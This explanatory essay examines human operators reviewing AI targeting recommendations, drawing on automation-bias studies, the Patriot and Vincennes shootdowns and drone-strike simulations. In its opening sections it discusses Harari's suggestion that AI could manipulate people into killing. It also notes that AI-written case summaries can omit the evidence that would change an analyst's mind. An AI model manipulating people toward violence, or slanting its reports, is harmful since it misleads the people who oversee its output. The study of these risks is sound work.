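# Human operators and AI targeting recommendations: can people be made to pull the trigger?

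## What did Harari claim, and what does a human operator decide?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose people and objects to attack, decide how to attack them and check the result. Computers have been used in this process for decades. More recently, several armed forces have adopted AI systems that search satellite images, intercepted messages and other data for possible targets and present them to a person, who accepts or rejects them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) examines the use of such systems in the American programme Project Maven, the Russia-Ukraine war and the Israel-Hamas war.

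Software of this kind is a decision-support system, or DSS. It gathers and analyses data and offers recommendations, and is designed to leave the decision to a person. Nadibaidze and her co-authors use the term because it is common in the debate, but they warn that "support" assumes the software strengthens the person's role, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari also makes a short argument about the person at the end of this process. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, he writes that computers will not need killer robots because they "could manipulate human beings to pull the trigger" (quoted in the Taipei Times's 2024 review). Harari was mainly a scholar of medieval military history before *Sapiens* made him famous in 2014, according to The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans*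 (2025).

### Persuaders and bureaucrats

In context, the sentence is about language. Just before it, Harari writes that prophets, poets and politicians have used words to manipulate societies for thousands of years, and that computers are now learning to do the same. A year earlier, in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk to the Frontiers Forum in Switzerland, Harari (2023) said that an AI with a mastery of language "can get humans to pull the trigger if it really needs to". He said it could do this through stories and intimacy, because a chatbot that talks with someone for long enough gets better at shaping its messages to that person, and people can grow attached to it whether or not it feels anything. The Jewish Independent's *Yuval Noah Harari warns AI can create religious texts* (2023) reported the talk as a warning that machine-written scriptures could attract followers, whom computers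 might then instruct to kill.

Two 2023 essays make the general case. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) called language "the master key to civilization" in their New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, and Berkowitz (2023) reproduces the passage in *AI Devouring Human Culture*. Harari adds in his Economist essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, that people wage wars, kill and accept death because they believe in some illusion.

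His evidence that a machine could exploit this is thin. He cites Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but he is struck that a chatbot could lead a man to risk his livelihood, and he asks what else it might induce people to do. He also cites Myanmar in 2016–17. According to the Taipei Times summary, Facebook's algorithms, which were meant to maximise engagement, promoted hateful propaganda against the Rohingya minority, which fuelled mass murder. Neither case shows a machine composing an argument for killing and persuading someone with it. Lemoine acted to protect a chatbot and harmed nobody. People did die in Myanmar, but the algorithms selected and spread material that humans had written, and Harari himself says that social media's early AI tools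 curated content and did not create it.

Harari made a different claim in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book with the magazine Noema. He said that people may still press the trigger in war, "but the orders will come from the AI bureaucrats". This could happen without anyone falling for a chatbot. He compares the AI to a tax lawyer, who would be helpless in the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system because the lawyer knows how it works. Similarly, an AI that can identify a headquarters cannot build a weapon, but it doesn't need to if an army has placed it inside an organisation that has weapons and people who know how to use them.

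The two claims require the machine to do very different things. To persuade, it must supply a motive that leads someone who was unwilling to kill, or had never thought of it, to accept killing. In the bureaucratic version, the army has already supplied the motive, the authority and the weapon. The soldier has accepted that he will attack enemy fighters, and the machine only selects which man or building. A number on a screen may be enough. The relevant human weakness is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it can operate without any story.

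The two cases also need different remedies. The first regulation Harari proposes, in the talk and in the Economist essay, is that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. This might make an AI that passes for a human friend less persuasive, but it would not help a targeting analyst, who already knows that the name on the screen came from a computer and may trust it more for that reason.

In *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, Nathan Gardels, who conducted the Noema interview, likens the AI bureaucrats to Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who in her view carried out a policy of extermination without reflecting on what he did. Gardels attributes this thoughtlessness to the machines, but in targeting it matters at least as much whether the person who approves their output is thinking.

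When Gardels raised the war in Gaza, Harari said he had written nothing about it because he was still unsure of the facts. Everyone he had talked to agreed that AI had sped up the finding of targets and that humans did the shooting, but he described two camps on how the AI's output was checked in between. One camp says the Israelis bomb what the AI tells them to bomb, and the people who should review its output lack the time, or perhaps the will. The other says the AI draws attention to a building nobody would have suspected, then analysts go through all the relevant data, and the army strikes only if the evidence is compelling. "I'm not sure which camp to believe," Harari said. He thought it very likely that practice varied over the war, with more tolerance at some times than at others for false positives (civilians or civilian buildings that the system marks as military).

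This last remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the orders come from the AI. If the tolerance for false positives went up and down, presumably people changed it, and some officer decided how much certainty was enough. Harari could answer that an AI learns and changes by itself, so whoever sets the rule cannot foresee everything the system will do under it. Both can be true of the same system, which is a reason to examine who sets what and who sees what throughout the process.

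### One target, from data to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional man called Christo through such a process. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The story is simplified, and nearly everything in it that could go wrong does, so it is useful for seeing where errors can enter but not for estimating how often they do.

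An army at war is watching a town in the neighbouring country, from which the enemy has launched attacks. Software scans satellite images for changes and in one month marks twelve sites as unusual. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws an electronic boundary around the building, and software then logs every phone that crosses it, dozens a day. People have already decided which town to watch, what counts as unusual and where the boundary runs, though nobody has yet made a decision about Christo.

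Detection comes next, when a phone crosses the boundary and sends a text message that software intercepts and translates. The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst on duty can see the original message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst could in principle refuse to go on without a translator, but trusts the machine translation.

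The DSS then uses telecoms registration data to match the phone to Christo, aged 30, and scores how likely he is to belong to the enemy army on a scale from 1 to 10. He gets a seven, and the system classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. This amounts to a nomination, which is a proposal by a system or an analyst to treat a person or object as a target. Somebody chose seven as the cut-off, and Christo would not have counted as a member if they had chosen eight. The analyst who now has his file on the screen cannot change the cut-off and learns nothing about the people who scored six.

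The rules require the analyst to review the rating and confirm or reject it. Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes. The file contains machine-translated social media posts, some of which software has labelled as possible support for the enemy. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections and 20% of his Instagram followers are members of the enemy army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and hacked street cameras have recorded him near one of its main bases three times. A man who delivers bread to the base and has several cousins in the army might leave much the same traces. The analyst cannot verify the posts in time, skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating.

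The system generates an intelligence report that goes to the unit's command. The commanders can reject it or ask for more, but they are reading the software's summary of its own case, along with an analyst's agreement. In the story, they sign off quickly and send a surveillance drone. Harari's two claims could both apply at this step. A language model that drafts such a report is writing an argument for killing someone, whatever its designers intended, and a well-written report might sway a commander more than the number seven alone would.

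The drone flies over the community centre, and its software detects three trucks and what it classifies as large boxes or crates. It also labels four people as men of military age, based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected to the recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. The proposal began with one man's score and now includes a convoy and four people the analyst has seen only as outlines.

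From here on, procedures differ between armed forces, and between a strike planned over days and one against a convoy about to drive off. In a planned strike, a legal adviser will typically consider whether the target is lawful under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. Specialists estimate the collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian objects that the attack can be expected to cause. Software can be used here too. Nadibaidze and colleagues list calculating the likely effects of particular weapons, which militaries sometimes call weaponeering, among the uses of DSS. The specialists see a map, the expected reach of the blast and an estimate of who is nearby, and they can recommend a smaller weapon, a different time or no strike. The adviser can object, but the decision usually stays with the commander. All of them tend to rely on the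 identification made earlier in the chain. If Christo actually delivers bread, an accurate estimate of the damage to the houses next door will not correct that mistake.

Strictly speaking, the commander who authorises the strike gives the approval. This officer sees the nomination, the legal advice and the damage estimate, and can refuse, postpone or send the case back. The crew that carries out the attack sees live video and can usually break off if, for example, children appear. But the crew may know very little about why a building is on the target list, so the person who literally pulls the trigger can be the one least able to question the choice of target.

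After a strike, analysts assess what it hit by comparing before-and-after images, perhaps with software that marks the differences. They can no longer refuse the strike, but they can record a mistake. If they instead record the dead as fighters because the system had classed them that way, the error goes unrecorded and the system will look more accurate than it is.

An operator can be any of several people who review, forward or approve a nomination, and each can reject something different. The analyst can reject the score. The commander can reject the strike but has probably not seen the posts or the phone records, and the crew can reject the timing of the strike.

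### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

An autonomous weapon differs from a DSS at the end of this chain. Nadibaidze and colleagues, following the International Committee of the Red Cross, define it as a weapon that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Both could use the same image-recognition model, but its output goes to a screen in a DSS and to the weapon itself in an autonomous weapon. Discussion at the United Nations has long concentrated on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and her co-authors argue that this has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may prove more influential. Harari's own imagery mixes the two. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records that at Davos in January 2026 he compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. A knife like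 that would not need an operator, so the comparison fits an autonomous weapon better than the system that nominated Christo.

AI has also changed what an operator can check. An older DSS follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. The Danish review gives the example of software that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. An officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. A system that has learned its patterns from large amounts of data is often a black box, meaning the path from input to output is hard to follow. The analyst can look at Christo's phone calls and disagree with the seven, but probably cannot work out how the system got it from the calls and the posts.

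Militaries and their critics use three phrases for the person's role. With a human in the loop, no strike goes ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene once it is running. A DSS has a human in the loop. A system with a human on the loop is already an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing.

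The practical difference between consent and veto is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a system produces thirty nominations an hour and an operator needs three minutes for each, as long as Christo got. The operator gets through twenty. If the system waits for consent, the other ten stay on the list and nobody attacks them. If it acts unless someone vetoes it, it attacks those ten although no one has looked at them. The usual argument for a veto is based on defence against incoming missiles, where waiting a few seconds for permission can mean losing a ship and its crew. The argument is much weaker for a man in a town, who can often still be found tomorrow.

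An operator who falls behind can also spend less time on each nomination. At two minutes each, the operator can review all thirty in the hour, and at twenty seconds each, 180. A person must still press the button for each strike. But if approval has become routine and only a rejection has to be explained to a superior, the operator makes a real decision only when saying no. This works like a veto, except that the operator has personally approved every strike.

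## Why do operators defer to machines, and when do they refuse?

An operator who approves nearly every nomination may be doing the job well. If a system is right 95% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 95% of the time, and someone who never opens the file will agree only slightly more often. Because the approval rate barely distinguishes the two, research on automation bias concentrates on cases where the machine is wrong and the operator could have discovered the error from other evidence.

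Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake in such cases. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice. The analyst who confirmed Christo's score of seven made this error if Christo only delivers bread. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, which in targeting can also lead to a strike. Suppose the software normally marks hospitals with a warning, but its data doesn't include a clinic that opened last month. An analyst who looks no further because there is no warning fails to stop an attack that recent photographs would have ruled out.

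Complacency, a related term, means reduced monitoring. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) follows an earlier review in defining it as detecting a system's malfunctions less well than people do when they perform the task by hand. An operator can be complacent for months without harming anyone, as long as the machine works, whereas automation bias shows up in a particular decision. The two overlap because someone who has stopped watching will also miss the evidence against a recommendation. But a person can read all of that evidence and still follow the machine.

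### Students, pilots and a faulty aid

Much of the early research came from aviation, where manufacturers had put computers into the cockpit partly to reduce human error. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

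Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka then studied the question in the laboratory. *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

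Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges, overlooked 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, which would be reason enough to install it if only the total mattered. But the total counts every mistake equally. That is fine for gauges in a simulator but much less suitable for targeting, where nobody can take back a strike on the wrong person.

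The participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one. The commission result also lacks a comparison group, because people working without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. I still would not dismiss the result as something only students would do.

A 2023 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found that wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that less experienced radiologists followed the advice more often. But a 1998 study of pilots found that the more experienced ones were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

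Skitka's students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. To find out whether people in their position see the contrary evidence and discount it or never look at it, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario based on the engine fire. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, and the gauges indicated a failure in engine 2. She told the students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down, using eighteen versions of the question with different details. They generally followed the more reliable source and on average showed no preference for the computer. Skitka infers that people in the simulator made commission errors because they had not checked the gauges.

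The inference is reasonable, but the written scenario removed the joystick and the time pressure, and it supplied reliability figures, which operators seldom have. Christo's seven came without a reliability figure. Across the eighteen choices, some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, a split that the average hides.

### What makes it easy to agree

The simplest explanation for deference is that checking takes effort. People tend to do as little mental work as a task allows, and accepting a machine's output lets them skip the search for evidence. In a 2017 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. When its advice was wrong, they made more errors of both kinds than students without advice, even in simple cases. This was partly because they looked up less of the information that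 could have exposed the mistake.

Skitka and her co-authors argued in 2000 that when contrary information is easy to reach, whether people follow a computer's bad advice depends a lot on how strongly they believe computers are superior. When it is hard to reach, attention and effort matter more. An army can therefore change how often its analysts make mistakes by changing how easily they can reach the evidence, without changing the algorithm. More analysts will consult the original text message and a translator if both are one click away than if they have to phone another building.

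In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance, and sometimes under time pressure. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often, but when they did, it made their estimates worse by a larger margin. Automation bias doesn't require a heavy workload either, since a review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan.

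Belief in the machine's authority matters too. In Skitka's simulator, students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). In experiments in 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues found that most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. Participants who were told why the aid might err trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Explanations meant to make operators more critical can therefore also lead them to excuse a machine's poor record.

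Responsibility is harder to study. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for errors of commission. But she asked them afterwards, and they may have described the aid as responsible because they had followed it. A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. A partner who helped monitor the system made no significant difference to either kind of error. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. Still, officers and crews further along a kill chain have other duties too, so an army cannot assume that each extra person adds an independent check.

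Formal accountability may not help much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. But the researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

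People sometimes defer to a machine without overestimating its reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software for predicting reoffending especially reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A targeting analyst could reason the same way. If she rejects a nomination and the man later kills soldiers, she can be blamed for the rejection, but if she approves it and he turns out to be a baker, she can point to the seven. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, and training her to think more critically would not change her incentives.

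They also exclude cases where the operator had no reasonable chance to check, for example because of an impossible workload. They consider that wrongful use of the system and blame whoever set it up. The analyst in the Airwars story had three minutes and no translator. If nobody could have verified the posts in that time, the problem was the schedule rather than the analyst's bias. But the analyst also skipped the rest of the evidence, some of which might have been readable in three minutes, so the same approval could involve both bias and wrongful use.

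### Why reliable machines get less scrutiny

Lyell and Coiera's review found that participants made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of American army cadets, quotes this finding.

Operators could reasonably check a machine less often as it becomes more reliable. Suppose the machine is wrong with probability *p*, a check exposes the mistake with probability *d*, and an undetected mistake causes a loss *L*. A check is worth the effort *c* only if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *p* falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the expected benefit of each check falls a hundredfold, while the effort stays the same. In targeting, *L* includes the lives of everyone in the building, so the check should usually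 be worth making even then. But the operator has to make the effort, while most of the loss falls on other people.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The review's comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two kinds of automation differ in more than average accuracy. People who use a machine of varying quality also see it fail, and seeing those failures may keep them checking. If so, a very accurate machine whose rare failures were conspicuous might not produce the same effect.

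Targeting operators may see few failures. An analyst who confirms a score often never learns who the person was, and if the army's records simply copy the system's classification, even a mediocre system will look consistently accurate. Its users could then become no more vigilant than they would be with an excellent system.

A more accurate system can let fewer errors through in total even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a system gets 100 of 1,000 nominations wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 wrong nominations get through. If it gets ten wrong and reviewers catch none, ten get through, so the army kills fewer people by mistake even though its reviewers contribute nothing.

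### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine without checking the contrary evidence available. In the strong form, the operator has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. An analyst shows the weak form if she confirms Christo's score of seven without opening his call records. She shows the strong form if she opens them, notices that he rings the base just before each bread delivery, and still confirms the score because she assumes the system has information she lacks.

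They treat weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as deference, where the operator gives a judgement more credit simply because it comes from the system. The difference matters when designing a human check, because more time and easier access to the evidence could help an analyst who doesn't look at it, but would do little for one who has looked and still defers.

Skitka's written scenarios suggest that the weak form explains most commission errors. The evidence for the strong form is newer. In the pathology experiment, the experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and replaced their own assessment with the AI's in 67 cases. Switching improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of all the estimates, as strong automation bias.

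One objection is that these pathologists may simply have been unsure of themselves, and that it is rational to follow a good adviser when unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user feels. That definition is right but hard to apply to single cases. People who sensibly defer when in doubt will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and calling only those cases biased relies on hindsight. Among the 67 changes, harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones by nine, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

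A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024 is more persuasive. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then received advice and chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who had judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Many players therefore dropped a clear view of their own when they thought the contrary advice came from an AI. But this was only a game, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would do the same with a life at stake.

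### Do these effects hold for current AI?

Skitka's aid displayed short instructions about gauges, which are much simpler than a summary of a person's life compiled from phone records. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review more recent evidence in *International AI Safety Report* and conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. In the largest experiment they describe, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The newer work therefore gives some support to both older explanations, effort and authority.

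The review also reports that three months after a group of clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. This is a single study, and Bengio and colleagues say research on lost skills is at an early stage. If the same happens to image analysts, an army that introduces a human check may have a weaker one three months later, even with the same staff.

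They add that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. None of these percentages therefore applies to a targeting cell, though the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Language models also make the original definition harder to apply. In Skitka's simulator, the gauge that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. When software summarizes a case, it also selects the evidence, and it may leave out the fact that would have changed the analyst's mind. The analyst can then read every word attentively and still approve a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that current AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, which gives the analyst even less reason to check the raw data.

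### Algorithm aversion

People also reject advice from machines when it is as good as or better than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. This usually happens after they see the machine make a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues for the finding that people who have watched an algorithm err avoid it even when it clearly outperforms human judgement.

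The same person can defer to a machine and later become averse to it. Someone who expects too much of a machine loses more trust when it fails, and may go from checking its recommendations too little to ignoring them altogether. In an army, one notorious error might have this effect on a whole unit. Operators who never hear about errors have little reason to become averse.

A high approval or rejection rate doesn't by itself prove automation bias or algorithm aversion. If an analyst rejects Christo's seven because she recognises the bakery's van, she has better information than the system. A soldier who refuses every nomination because he doesn't want to kill anyone isn't judging algorithms. The standard for comparison is calibrated reliance, which means following advice as often as its accuracy justifies. This standard is incomplete, because an operator could reject 10% of a 90% accurate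 system's recommendations and still pick the wrong 10%.

The harm done by wrongly accepting or wrongly refusing a recommendation depends on the task. A wrong refusal usually does far more harm on a ship under missile attack than in the surveillance of a town. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This might make operators more willing to refuse a strike, but an air defence crew also has a reason to fire, because their own lives are at risk.

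### Two shootdowns

Writers on this subject most often cite two military cases, both from air defence: Patriot, a ground-based missile system of the US Army, and Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. A person must order the attack except in the most automatic mode, in which the system can fire unless a person intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two because the technology is similar but the Army and the Navy taught their crews to use it very differently.

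During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents. In those cases, the system misidentified the track (the radar's record of a moving object), and a person confirmed the attack.

Automation bias plausibly describes how Patriot crews behaved. The system had earned a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time, and critics said the Army's training consisted of rote drills. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of the resulting attitude as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the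 Pentagon in 2005, found a series of human and machine failures. It blamed an operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software that did not suit the mission.

It is less clear whether the bias was weak or strong. The engineer Mary Cummings, writing about time-critical decision support in 2004, defined automation bias as disregarding contradictory information, or not searching for it, once one has accepted a computer's solution, which covers both forms. Jovchevski and colleagues, who cite her on the shootdowns, write that the operators had noticed incorrect displays and still complied with the system's classification, which would be strong bias. But they count operators as biased only if the operators had a reasonable chance to act on what they had noticed. The crews had seconds to decide, and their organisation had taught them to trust the machine, so much of the responsibility belongs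 to the people who wrote the guidance.

The USS Vincennes is supposed to show the opposite failure. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of this Aegis cruiser mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending. In a later paper, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the crew rejected the system's output, and they use the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

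This is probably too simple. The later paper relies on the earlier one for the claim, so the two are not independent, and it states the claim more strongly. In 2024 the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", whereas algorithm aversion requires people to know what the machine advises and reject it.

The word "identified" is also ambiguous here. By the 2024 paper's own description of Aegis, a sailor normally assigns each track an identity based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query known as identification friend or foe. The system can assign an identity automatically, but only if the crew has activated that function. So Aegis might have displayed a label that marked the aircraft as civilian, in which case the crew overrode a classification. Or it might have displayed only correct measurements, such as a rising altitude, from which a sailor should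 have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. In that case the crew misread an instrument, and there was no recommendation to override.

Stress and expectation could explain such a misreading. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before. Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots they studied sometimes remembered seeing cues they expected but that had not been there. A crew that expects an attacking fighter may likewise report a descent that isn't on the screen.

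The Navy gave people a larger role than the Army did. Several sailors share the work of identifying a track, and a 1991 training manual reminds them that the identification equipment may be faulty. But it also says that if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, they must assume the contact is an enemy. The manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't establish what the Vincennes crew had learned. It does show that distrust of a machine need not make anyone slower to fire, because a sailor who doubts the equipment may still have to assume the aircraft is hostile.

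## Do civilians in experiments follow a machine's advice to kill?

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had civilians decide whether to kill in two simulations of drone warfare, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Skitka's students, who watched gauges, and the pathologists, who estimated tumour cells, did not have to make that decision.

In each of twelve rounds, a participant saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile at the site or withdraw.

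The robot could not process images. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, whatever the right answer was. Participants did not know this. The robot told them it could analyse such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not protect the innocent by never firing.

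### What happened when the robot disagreed

The first experiment had 135 undergraduate participants. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and the rest saw the same robot projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no difference to its influence. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and in 61.9% of cases their decision about the missile went against their first identification. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy was only 53.8%, little better than chance, after the robot disagreed.

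The accuracy of final choices fell to about 50% only in the rounds with disagreement, though UC Merced's press release, *Study*, gives the impression that it fell that far overall. If accuracy stayed near 72% in the other half of the rounds, about 63% of all final answers were right.

The second experiment recruited 423 American adults online, with an average age of 42. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications and 66.7% of their decisions about force. After these disagreements, their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

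This time the researchers compared three robots. One was the animated humanoid from the first experiment. Another was a machine with cameras that spoke with the same voice and made the same remarks. The third looked like that machine but, after a spoken introduction, only displayed its verdict in a text box. The two talking robots commented on people's choices, for example by thanking someone for changing his mind or asking why he was withdrawing when he and the robot agreed that the targets were enemies.

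Those remarks, a crude form of persuasion, added little. Participants reversed 67.9% of identifications for the humanoid, 68.9% for the talking machine and 65.1% for the text box. A label on a screen, without a face or an argument, was therefore enough to produce most of the effect. Christo's analyst had roughly the same thing. The result supports Harari's claim about bureaucrats more than his claim about persuaders.

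The percentages include both people who spared a target they had first called an enemy and people who fired on a target they had first called an ally. In both experiments, participants were more reluctant to change an "ally" judgement than an "enemy" one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm than by bad advice not to harm.

We can only estimate how much less willing participants were to switch to firing than to switch to sparing. Assuming that the paper's regression is logistic, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of reversing a decision about force in the first experiment were about twice as high when participants had first called the target an enemy as when they had called it an ally. If they first called half of the targets allies, then when the robot disagreed, they fired at slightly more than half of the supposed allies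 and spared about 70% of the supposed enemies.

### Which answers did people give up?

A random adviser is sometimes right, so some of these reversals corrected a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were more likely to reverse a first answer if it was wrong, and the percentages can be roughly estimated from their other figures.

If first answers in the first experiment were as accurate in rounds where the robot disagreed as they were elsewhere, 721 of every 1,000 first answers in those rounds were right and 279 were wrong. Participants reversed 583 of the 1,000, and the number of right answers fell by 183. That fall is the difference between the number of right answers reversed and the number of wrong ones reversed, so participants reversed 383 right answers and 200 wrong ones, or about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

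If participants had reversed the same number of answers at random, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. It fell less than that, so they were still using some of what they had seen, but not enough to keep the reversals from lowering their accuracy.

The same calculation for the second experiment implies that people gave up 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's own finding that they gave up wrong answers more readily. The published figures are consistent only if first answers were right in more than 75% of the rounds with disagreement, compared with 65% overall. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap across some 2,500 rounds, so either the two sets of rounds differed for some other reason or one of the figures is wrong. The 53% from the first experiment is more reliable than the 72%, because it barely changes if first answers in the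 rounds with disagreement were right anywhere from 65% to 80% of the time. The 72% depends more on the assumed rate.

### When is it rational to switch?

Suppose a person is right with probability *h*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the adviser is

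*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This is greater than one half whenever *a* is greater than *h*. A person who is right 72% of the time and disagrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time should switch, because the adviser is right in 78% of such disagreements. If the adviser is only guessing, the person's first answer is still 72% likely to be right, so the person should give the adviser's opinion no weight. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a more general model and reaches a similar conclusion: taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt when it is less accurate.

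Most of Holbrook's participants seem to have thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability 3.78 and their own 2.85 on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). They used the robot as a sensible person would use an adviser he believed to be good. The larger the gap they saw between its ability and their own, the more they reversed their answers. In the first experiment, they had been 66% confident on average in the answers they kept and 49% in those they gave up.

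Participants gave these ratings of the robot's ability after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, tested for this problem by asking some participants what they expected of an AI adviser before they saw its guesses. Their answers were similar to those that others gave afterwards. This weakens the objection, but findings from lie detection may not apply to drone strikes.

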